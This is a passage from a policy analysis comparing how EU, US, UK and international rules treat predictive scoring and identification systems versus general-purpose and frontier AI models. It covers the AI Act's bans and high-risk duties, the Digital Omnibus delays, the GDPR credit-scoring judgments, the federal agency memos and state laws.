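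Relins and Birks would classify these products differently, because they hold that a system built on a general-purpose model remains general-purpose "however narrow its packaged task appears". NVIDIA allows a lower risk rating if engineers test a model within a defined setting and technically restrict it to that setting. Each position is partly right, since the restriction makes error rates measurable but the model keeps associations that a direct bias test may miss. A hiring product therefore needs both the outcome checks that suit a predictive system and indirect tests of its language model.

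The guidelines are not binding, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk hiring and credit systems to December 2027. Older laws on discrimination and data protection already apply to hiring and credit decisions, whatever kind of model produces the score.

Neither these laws nor the AI Act protects somebody on a military target list. If a language model ranks targets, a test for biological weapons knowledge will not show how many of the listed sites are schools. Only the armed forces can measure that, by checking a sample of the ranked sites against current images and recording how many are lawful targets.

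## European Union law

The EU's AI Act began as a law about uses of AI, most of them predictive. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no chapter on models. General-purpose systems entered the negotiations before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the talks between member states, drafted an article that largely exempted their developers. The member states' December 2022 position would have extended high-risk requirements to some of these systems, and in June 2023 the European Parliament asked for separate duties for what it called foundation models. Negotiators agreed on a chapter about general-purpose models in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The EU chose binding rules, whereas regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl.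 & Council*).

The AI Act's new chapter on general-purpose AI models left the earlier chapters in place. It has six articles, and another eight deal with enforcing it, while the chapter on high-risk systems has 44. The comparison is rough because a dozen of those 44 only regulate the bodies that certify products.

The Act's bans are better evidence on this question. Two of the four bans in the 2021 proposal concerned predictive systems: social scoring by public authorities and live face recognition by police. The final Act has six such bans. Negotiators extended the social scoring ban to private companies and added bans on some crime prediction, on scraping faces from the internet, on emotion recognition at work and in schools, and on software that infers traits such as race or sexual orientation from people's bodies. They agreed on these restrictions in the same talks where they argued about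 chatbots.

### What the Act bans

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording of the bans, and each has limits that matter for the systems described so far.

The ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A welfare agency that scores claimants from its own benefit records can argue that the context is the same and that the checks are justified. One example of a banned system in the Commission's February 2025 guidelines is a welfare fraud tool that relies on facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. The Dutch benefits office's use of citizenship comes close to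 this. But the guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

The Act also bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Software that helps officers assess a person's involvement in a crime is exempt if verifiable facts already link the person to the crime. A tool like COMPAS, which also uses past offences, would probably be classed as high-risk rather than banned.

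This ban does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen, because they concern places. They also seem to fall outside the high-risk list, since its policing entries cover only systems that assess people or evidence. The patrol software that learns from its own records would therefore face neither a ban nor high-risk duties. In 2023 the Parliament wanted to ban location-based forecasts too.

Face scraping means building or expanding a face database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, as the American company Clearview AI did. The ban does not cover searches of official collections, such as the driving-licence photographs that led Detroit police to Robert Williams.

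Live face recognition is banned only for police in public places, and police may still use it for three purposes:

- to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life
- to find suspects in 16 listed kinds of crime, from murder to sabotage, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

A country must first pass a law that allows such use. A judge or independent authority must also approve each use, although in an emergency police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. EU law does not bind British police forces, but they would find it hard to run a general watchlist of wanted people under these rules, because every name would have to fit one of the three purposes.

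### Enforcement so far

These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines for breaking them since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No fine appears to have become public by early December 2026. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the rules' first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI laboratories.

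The bans may have worked even without fines, because vendors may have quietly withdrawn products or never offered them. But different bodies enforce the bans and the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. National authorities enforce most of the bans, and several countries were late in setting these authorities up.

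Some cases will be hard to decide. In 2025, for example, Hungary changed its law to let police use face recognition to identify people at prohibited gatherings, such as Budapest Pride. Attending a prohibited gathering is not among the 16 listed crimes. Whether the Act's ban applies therefore depends largely on whether a system counts as "real-time" when police submit photographs for comparison soon after an event. The Act counts short delays as real time but does not say how short they must be.

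### Duties for high-risk systems

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which systems may be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. A second group of high-risk systems is AI used as a safety component of regulated products, such as medical devices.

Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Several match the failures in earlier sections closely:

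| Provider's duty | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Examine what the training data are supposed to measure | Medical costs used in place of illness |
| Check for bias, especially where outputs influence later data | Feedback loops |
| State the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its results for particular groups | Cognitec's false positives for Black women |
| Help human overseers stay aware of automation bias | Investigators who treated a face match as evidence |
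| Monitor the system after its release | Amsterdam's bias, which reversed in use |

No comparable list exists for general-purpose models, so the duties on predictive systems are stronger in content. Their weakness is that providers assess their own compliance before release in seven of the eight areas. Biometric systems need an outside examiner unless the provider has followed official technical standards. The law also sets no maximum error rate. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider is the first to judge what that is.

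An organisation that uses a high-risk system, called the deployer, must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it is being used to help make decisions about them. Public bodies that deploy these systems, and companies that use them for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. A private employer that uses a hiring tool does not have to make this assessment.

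The list leaves out software that detects financial fraud, and in insurance it covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The insurer in the earlier example, most of whose fraud flags were false, would probably have none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Australia's Robodebt would not count as an AI system, because the Act's definition requires software to infer its outputs, and the official explanation of that definition excludes systems that run on rules written solely by people.

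Article 6(3) also exempts a system in a listed area from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgment itself, documents its reasons and registers the system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a city that ranked welfare recipients as Rotterdam did could not avoid the duties by calling the ranking preparation for an investigation.

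### Armies, police and borders

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A system that a private contractor uses to select targets for an army is therefore exempt. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, because software that an army shares with the police falls under the Act when the police use it. National security is harder to define because EU law leaves it to member states, and a government could try to describe ordinary surveillance as national security.

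Police and border agencies have duties for high-risk systems too, but they face less outside scrutiny because they register their systems in a closed section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Amsterdam's welfare model was listed in a public register, which helped reporters examine it, but they could not look up a police model in the same way.

The Act normally requires two qualified people to confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it. Countries can waive this for police, migration and border work if they consider it disproportionate. For face searches of recorded images, police need approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours, but not when they are first identifying a suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime. That exception would probably have covered the search that led to Robert Williams, which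 began with a video of the theft. The Act also forbids police to make decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on such a match. This rule, like a ban on arrests from a match alone, might not have protected Williams.

The longest delay applies to AI components of the EU's own databases for borders, visas, asylum and criminal records, including ETIAS, the travel authorisation system. Components put into service before 2 August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply with everything except the bans.

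### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The stand-alone high-risk duties should have started on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, postponed them. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The member states followed on 29 June, and the law firm Cooley notes that the change entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The timetable is now as follows:

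| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; fines for breaking the bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the rules for models; disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes; notice to people exposed to emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; machine-readable labels from generative systems already on the market |
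| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk duties (moved from 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (moved from 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for public authorities' older high-risk systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Duties for AI already in the large EU databases |

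Both new bans concern generated content. One covers systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider violates a ban by designing a system to produce such material, or by releasing, without reasonable safeguards, a system that foreseeably produces it. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is the same as for the older bans.

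The exemption for systems already on the market may matter more than the delay itself. A high-risk system that reached the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that this exemption applies to the type and model, not to the individual copy. A company that sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore sell the same version to other employers in 2029 without any high-risk duties. The 2024 law had a similar rule with a cut-off in August 2026, so the Omnibus gave vendors another 16 months to release products that may never come under the duties. It remains unclear how much retraining counts as a significant change.

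Public authorities do not get this permanent exemption, but they have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. The 2024 law already set that deadline, and only for older systems, although Cooley lists it as a new deadline for public-sector systems in general. A system that an authority first introduces in 2028 has to comply from the start. An older fraud model could still run for six years after the Act entered into force without meeting the high-risk requirements, which is longer than Rotterdam used its model.

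### Whether the delay shows neglect

In the EU, binding duties on predictive systems come later than those on general-purpose models. The list of high-risk uses was in the first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, but the duties attached to it will start no earlier than December 2027. The chapter on general-purpose models took shape in 2023, and its duties began in August 2025. It is less clear whether legislators set predictive systems aside or met a practical obstacle.

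The Commission sought the delay because the technical standards for measuring accuracy and testing for bias were not ready. A company cannot easily prove that its system's accuracy is "appropriate" before anyone has agreed how to measure it. The final regulation also cites the unfinished standards and adds that many countries had been slow to appoint their authorities. The Commission had first proposed to start the duties once standards were available, and by December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems. Legislators preferred a fixed date, which prevents further delay unless they change the law again.

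More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package in November 2025, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. They object to the delay mainly because it leaves people exposed to known harms while they wait for the protection the EU had promised.

The missing standards explain only part of what legislators postponed. A welfare office can tell claimants that it is scoring them, and consider in advance whom the score might harm, without a technical standard. Legislators nevertheless postponed those duties to December 2027 along with the technical ones. The Commission added to the uncertainty by missing its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk and publishing only a draft that May.

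Developers of general-purpose models had no official standards either, but the Commission organised a voluntary code of practice for them, which was ready just before their duties began. It did not arrange a comparable stopgap for high-risk systems. This suggests that the Commission gave general-purpose models priority, though their rules were also easier to write. A few dozen companies make such models, whereas the high-risk rules have to work for exam software, credit scores and border checks.

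Some evidence counts against the claim of neglect. The Omnibus also postponed the duty to label generative systems' output in a machine-readable format, but only by four months and only for systems already on the market. The delay for stand-alone high-risk systems lasts 16 months and covers new systems as well. One duty covering predictive systems started on time in August 2026. Organisations must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them or sort them by biometric data, with an exception for criminal investigations.

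The Omnibus also made bias easier to detect. An agency that wants to know whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group usually needs data on ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to test for bias under strict conditions. The new rule extends this permission to deployers and to other systems, and the European Parliament and Council of the European Union mention risk-scoring tools for public permits. The change removes a reason for not testing, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that it does not require anyone to test.

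The clearest sign that EU law regulates classification and prediction systems less strictly is in the 2024 law, which predates the Omnibus. Under that law, a general-purpose model released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027 even if its developer never changes it, but a private company's hiring or credit system from the same period need not comply unless its design changes significantly. Late standards were not yet the reason for less strict treatment when legislators adopted these rules.

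None of this shows that interest in chatbots caused the delay. Companies and governments that wanted lighter rules had their own reasons to support the delay, and the high-risk duties would have been hard to introduce even without ChatGPT.

### Credit scores and data protection law

Older law already gives people in the EU some protection against automated decisions, and judges have strengthened it since ChatGPT appeared. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A company can exploit a weakness in this rule by having one organisation compute a person's score and another make the decision.

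The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how the bureau had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The court saw that this left a gap, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, claimed to fall outside the rule.

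The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bureau then needs one of Article 22's exceptions, such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they do not object.

The court's reasoning could apply well beyond credit. If caseworkers stop payments almost every time a model gives a high score, the score arguably determines the outcome, even though a person signs the letter. But the court did not define "strongly". In Dane County, the judge's decisions usually matched the score's recommendation, but they matched almost as often when the judge had not seen the score. A European court would have to decide whether that counts as drawing strongly on the score. Article 22 also requires a legal or similarly serious effect, so an agency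 could argue that a score which only triggers an investigation does not qualify.

A second judgment, in February 2025, made scores easier to contest. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their own data led to the result, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

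These rights already apply, but they mostly help people who know they have been scored and have time to challenge the score. The GDPR does not require a credit bureau to publish its error rates for different groups, and a person cannot work them out from an explanation of their own score.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a separate bill on data law. The new text would list the conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company can treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would make the contract exception easier for lenders to use. The bill was still a proposal when the Digital Omnibus on AI passed in mid-2026, and the Omnibus did not alter Article 22.

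## Policy in the United States, the United Kingdom and international bodies

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. Presidents have made most federal AI policy by executive order, which a successor can cancel. Several states have written their own AI laws. Britain asks existing regulators to deal with AI, and most international agreements on AI are voluntary.

### Two tracks in Washington

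According to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT's popularity shifted American policymakers' attention from harms in the use of AI to the dangers of what models can do. By October 2023, members of Congress had held more than a dozen hearings on AI within a year and introduced over 50 AI bills. Most of the bills concerned risks such as deceptive content, new model capabilities and technology transfer. The figures include no earlier year for comparison, so they show that Congress took up generative models but not whether it dropped other issues.

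The White House's *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered both kinds of system. It required developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, to report their training plans, protections against theft and red-team test results to the Commerce Department. It also required the White House budget office, OMB, to write rules for federal agencies' own use of AI.

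OMB issued those rules in March 2024 as memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Initial Analysis of the new U.S. governance for Federal Agency use*, agencies had to adopt the practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using any system that did not comply. The analysis also found guidance on biometrics throughout the memo.

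President Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the two sets of duties then developed differently:

| | Developers of large models | Federal agencies' own AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under Biden's order | Mandatory reports above 10²⁶ FLOP | Minimum practices by December 2024, or stop |
| 2025 | No replacement | New memo in April: minimum practices by April 2026, or stop |
| 2026 | Voluntary access before release; voluntary accord | Deadline passes on 3 April with several departments late |

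Federal oversight of large models returned in May 2026, when several developers agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models, according to EY. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as an expansion of voluntary oversight that does not require licensing. The order calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. An earlier draft would have asked developers to share their models up to 90 days before release, but the signed version reduced this to 30 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

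### The budget office's second memo

The rules for agencies stayed largely the same after the change of president. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued as memo M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 and merged the two earlier categories into one, "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect, including effects on civil rights, safety, and access to credit, housing, jobs and government services.

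Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and let the public comment.

Parts of the memo suit predictive systems well. A system can count as AI even if it has few parameters or little training data, so a federal agency using a model like Rotterdam's would have these duties. A use can be high-impact even when a person makes the final decision, whereas Europe's Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. But the memo excludes software that follows only rules written by people, which would leave out a scheme like Robodebt and probably the fixed-rule detention score that ICE changed in 2017.

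An agency can also argue that a score is not the "principal basis" for a decision because its staff treat it as one factor among many. The memo exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and small pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices.

M-24-10 provided for notice to "negatively affected individuals", and the ACLU (2025) and other groups asked OMB to keep this protection. Vought's list of minimum practices omits it. The list does include appeals, but people seldom appeal a score they don't know about.

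### Which agencies complied

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when the April 2026 deadline passed. Reporters contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies, and had stopped four uses. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

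Other agencies reduced their duties by reclassifying systems. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records system was no longer high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same for two Microsoft Copilot products. These may have been sensible corrections, since none of the three sounds much like a system that decides who gets a benefit. But each agency decides whether its own systems count as high-impact, and so whether it has to do the work that the category requires.

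The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among five that neither answered FedScoop nor published an updated inventory. The gap is serious because Homeland Security runs Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and search for their faces in a database. The department had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been preparing for similar rules since March 2024.

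FedScoop's findings show which agencies completed the paperwork, but not whether they tested the systems well. Still, federal policy between early 2025 and late 2026 contradicts the claim that duties on predictive systems are always weaker than those on generative models. Agencies had to comply or stop using the systems, while developers of frontier models could choose whether to cooperate. However, the memo does not cover private banks or city police forces.

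### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado was the first state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions. Its 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess those systems' effects every year. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. They then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before any of its duties had begun, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

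The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), it covers technology whose output is used in decisions about a person's access to work, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning it must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome.

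The new law relies mainly on informing people and letting them appeal. Organisations must announce that they use such technology. According to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, they have 30 days after an adverse decision to explain it and the technology's role in it, and to tell the person how to request human review. The person can correct false data but not the score or prediction itself. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 most violators get 60 days to fix a problem before the attorney general can act.

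These rights would help a rejected borrower whose file contains somebody else's debt. They would help less when a system accurately predicts the wrong thing, such as medical costs instead of illness, because no single patient can see the problem from their own case. The earlier law's yearly assessments at least gave companies a reason to look for it.

Enforcement may also be light at first. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the attorney general's office has said it will initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants at least another twelve months or a binding grace period. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's company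 xAI sued over the 2024 act. But the state's October draft rules kept the January date, and Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date in late November.

### California and New York City

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but apply to fewer systems. They cover only businesses above certain limits, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue, and only technology that substantially replaces human decisions. The rules don't apply if a person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

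Suppose a bank's loan officers see a risk score for every applicant. If the officers meet California's test for human involvement, the state's rules do not apply, even if they nearly always agree with the score. Colorado's law does apply if the score makes a real difference to who gets a loan. A city that scored welfare recipients as Rotterdam did would fall outside California's rules because it is not a business. Colorado's law covers decisions about public benefits, but a city might argue that choosing whom to investigate is not yet a decision about access to them.

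California's rules give people more protection where they apply. A business must tell people about the system before using it, and must usually offer either an opt-out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the result. The rules make an exception for tools that only assess how well applicants would perform in a job or course, if the tools work and do not unlawfully discriminate.

New York City has had binding rules for longer. It has enforced its 2021 law on bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, and employers must publish a summary of each audit. The main measure is the impact ratio:

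impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. When researchers from Cornell University and other institutions checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers, but outsiders cannot tell which ones did.

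### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines by large numbers of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. An Illinois law goes further by requiring yearly independent audits, 葉 reports.

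The state measures stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Measure | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring audits | Hiring and promotion software | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | AI in employment | In effect since January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Decisions on work, credit, benefits and other areas | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California automated-decision rules | Decisions with little human involvement | Start 1 January 2027 |
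| California SB 53 | Frontier models | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Frontier models | Signed by September 2026 |

California allows the clearest comparison of timing because it completed SB 53, its frontier law, and its automated-decision rules in the same month. SB 53 took effect about three months later, while the duties on automated decisions will take effect after fifteen months. This may be partly because SB 53 affects a handful of developers and the other rules affect thousands of businesses. The timing follows no simple order across the states. The oldest binding rules in the table concern hiring, but Colorado's broad law on decisions is the one that legislators delayed, repealed and narrowed.

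The federal government has put pressure on both kinds of law. In a December 2025 order, the White House (2025) tied some discretionary funding to states' agreement not to enforce AI laws it objects to. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name, on the ground that the act's discrimination rules might force models to produce false results.

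### The White House accord and Congress

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, prevent the models from hacking other systems, and accept outside audits. A board committee at each company is to review the reports on internal controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the administration announced no means of enforcement. The accord contains no commitment about the error rates of systems that score or identify people.

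The main bills in Congress have the same focus. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before release, and SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None would override stronger state laws, so Colorado's law would remain if any of them passed.

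Congress also has a bill on automated decisions, the AI Civil Rights Act. It would stop companies from using biased algorithms in critical decisions and require tests before and after deployment (Office of Rep. Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act*, 2025). The Senate sent it to committee on 2 December 2025, the day it was introduced, and wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* lists no later action.

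More work has gone into frontier AI bills, but they have not become law either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills in summer 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. A person scored by a private company therefore still relies on older federal laws and the laws of their state for protection.

### Britain's change of approach

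In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, including fairness and people's ability to contest decisions. It proposed no new law. Eight months later the government hosted the Bletchley summit on frontier AI. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) traces this change to the release of well-known generative models and the perceived crisis that followed, in which AI was framed as posing "existential threats" to humanity. Cheung also suggests that the ability to set the agenda on digital policy is becoming a form of power in its own right.

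This is good evidence that ideas about generative models changed British policy, because it examines how policymakers framed the problem and what they then did. It does not show that regulators stopped working on predictive systems, and the data protection regulator has since audited police use of face recognition.

The summit's declaration, which 28 countries and the EU supported, mentioned older concerns such as fairness, bias and privacy. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that earlier international agreements had already covered nearly all of them. To these concerns the declaration added risks from highly capable general-purpose models, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also called for an international research network on frontier safety, but the older concerns got no comparable follow-up.

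The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 with a promise to study bias and misinformation as well as more extreme risks. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Predictive systems probably lost little scrutiny in practice, because the institute studied advanced models and the National Physical Laboratory tested police face recognition.

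The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, matters more to people whom software scores. After leaving the EU, Britain had kept Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions with few exceptions. The Act removed most of those restrictions. A letting agency can now reject tenants using software alone by citing its own legitimate interests. The older restrictions still apply to sensitive data, such as health and ethnicity.

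In exchange, the act requires organisations to tell people about such decisions, let them respond and give them a way to obtain human review. It also defines a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so the rules should still apply when an official approves every score without thought. But the change shifts the burden to the applicant, who must now object after the decision, whereas previously the company needed a specific ground before making it.

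British policy on face recognition is moving the other way. The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025, and in November 2026 it announced the safeguards and independent watchdog described earlier. These plans are not yet law. Britain has no statute on frontier models either, and Kraus noted in August 2025 that the government kept delaying one. Parliament may therefore legislate on police face recognition before it legislates on frontier models.

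### International agreements

Before ChatGPT, international work on AI consisted mostly of national strategies and general principles without legal force. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) describes the spread of generative models in late 2022 as a turning point. The three main efforts since then differ greatly in scope:

| | What it covers | Predictive systems | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
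| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Developers of advanced AI systems | Mostly outside | Voluntary |
| International AI Safety Report (2025 and 2026) | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Outside, though some of its evidence is relevant | None; it reviews research |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | AI that may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Inside, whatever the technique | Binds countries that ratify it |

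The G7 countries began the Hiroshima process in 2023 to study generative AI. Its code of conduct lists eleven actions, such as testing whether models could help someone make weapons, protecting models from theft and labelling their output. The code also mentions risks to human rights, but it addresses companies like OpenAI and Google and has no specific guidance for a welfare office that buys fraud-risk scores.

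Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix*, criticises the G7 process and the British summit for being dominated by a few rich countries and for treating generative AI mainly as a set of risks for experts to manage, with little role for the public. The criticism concerns how governments handled generative models, so shifting attention back to predictive systems would not address it.

The International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley, had a section on bias in its first edition in January 2025. The 2026 edition has no such section and concentrates on newer risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It still covers automation bias, because people also defer to general-purpose models.

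The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, started work on its convention before ChatGPT appeared. The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. It requires countries to make enough information available for people to contest decisions that AI has substantially influenced, a requirement well suited to scores used in welfare or policing. For other private companies, each country may either apply the convention's duties or take its own measures. The United States, an early signatory, had sought an exemption for private companies, according to Kraus. The convention also excludes national defence and lets countries exempt national security.

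Attention to frontier risks has not risen steadily either. Kraus points out that the G7's 2025 statement on AI never used the word "safety" and dealt mostly with growth and adoption. The decline of interest in predictive systems over those years may therefore partly reflect a wider loss of interest in AI risk among these governments.

### What document counts can show

The most direct count of policy attention comes from MIT researchers, who worked with CSET to classify about 1,000 laws, proposals and other documents by the kinds of AI they mention. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* found that task-specific, predictive and generative AI all received substantial attention, though less than the broad terms "AI systems" and "AI models". It also noted a lack of emphasis on frontier systems. This is evidence that policymakers did not simply forget about predictive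 systems.

The map does not show whether their share fell, because it reports totals without comparing the years before and after ChatGPT. Its documents are also mostly American federal proposals, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that the underlying archive includes only documents that address AI directly. The archive therefore omits ordinary credit and employment laws, although they protect people from unfair scores.

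It can also be hard to tell from a law's wording whether it covers predictive systems. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) identifies a family of legal definitions based on how a system affects decisions rather than on its technical abilities. Colorado's law works roughly this way. Such a law can regulate a fraud score without using the word "predictive", and a rule for "AI systems" may apply equally to a fraud score and a chatbot.

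The researchers used a language model to classify the documents and found that it too often marked a topic as covered. Such errors matter more when few documents cover the topic. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 documents discuss predictive AI. If the model correctly identifies 90 of them but also wrongly includes a tenth of the other 900, it will report 180 documents, half of them incorrectly. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the researchers compared five language models with human reviewers, but on only six documents.

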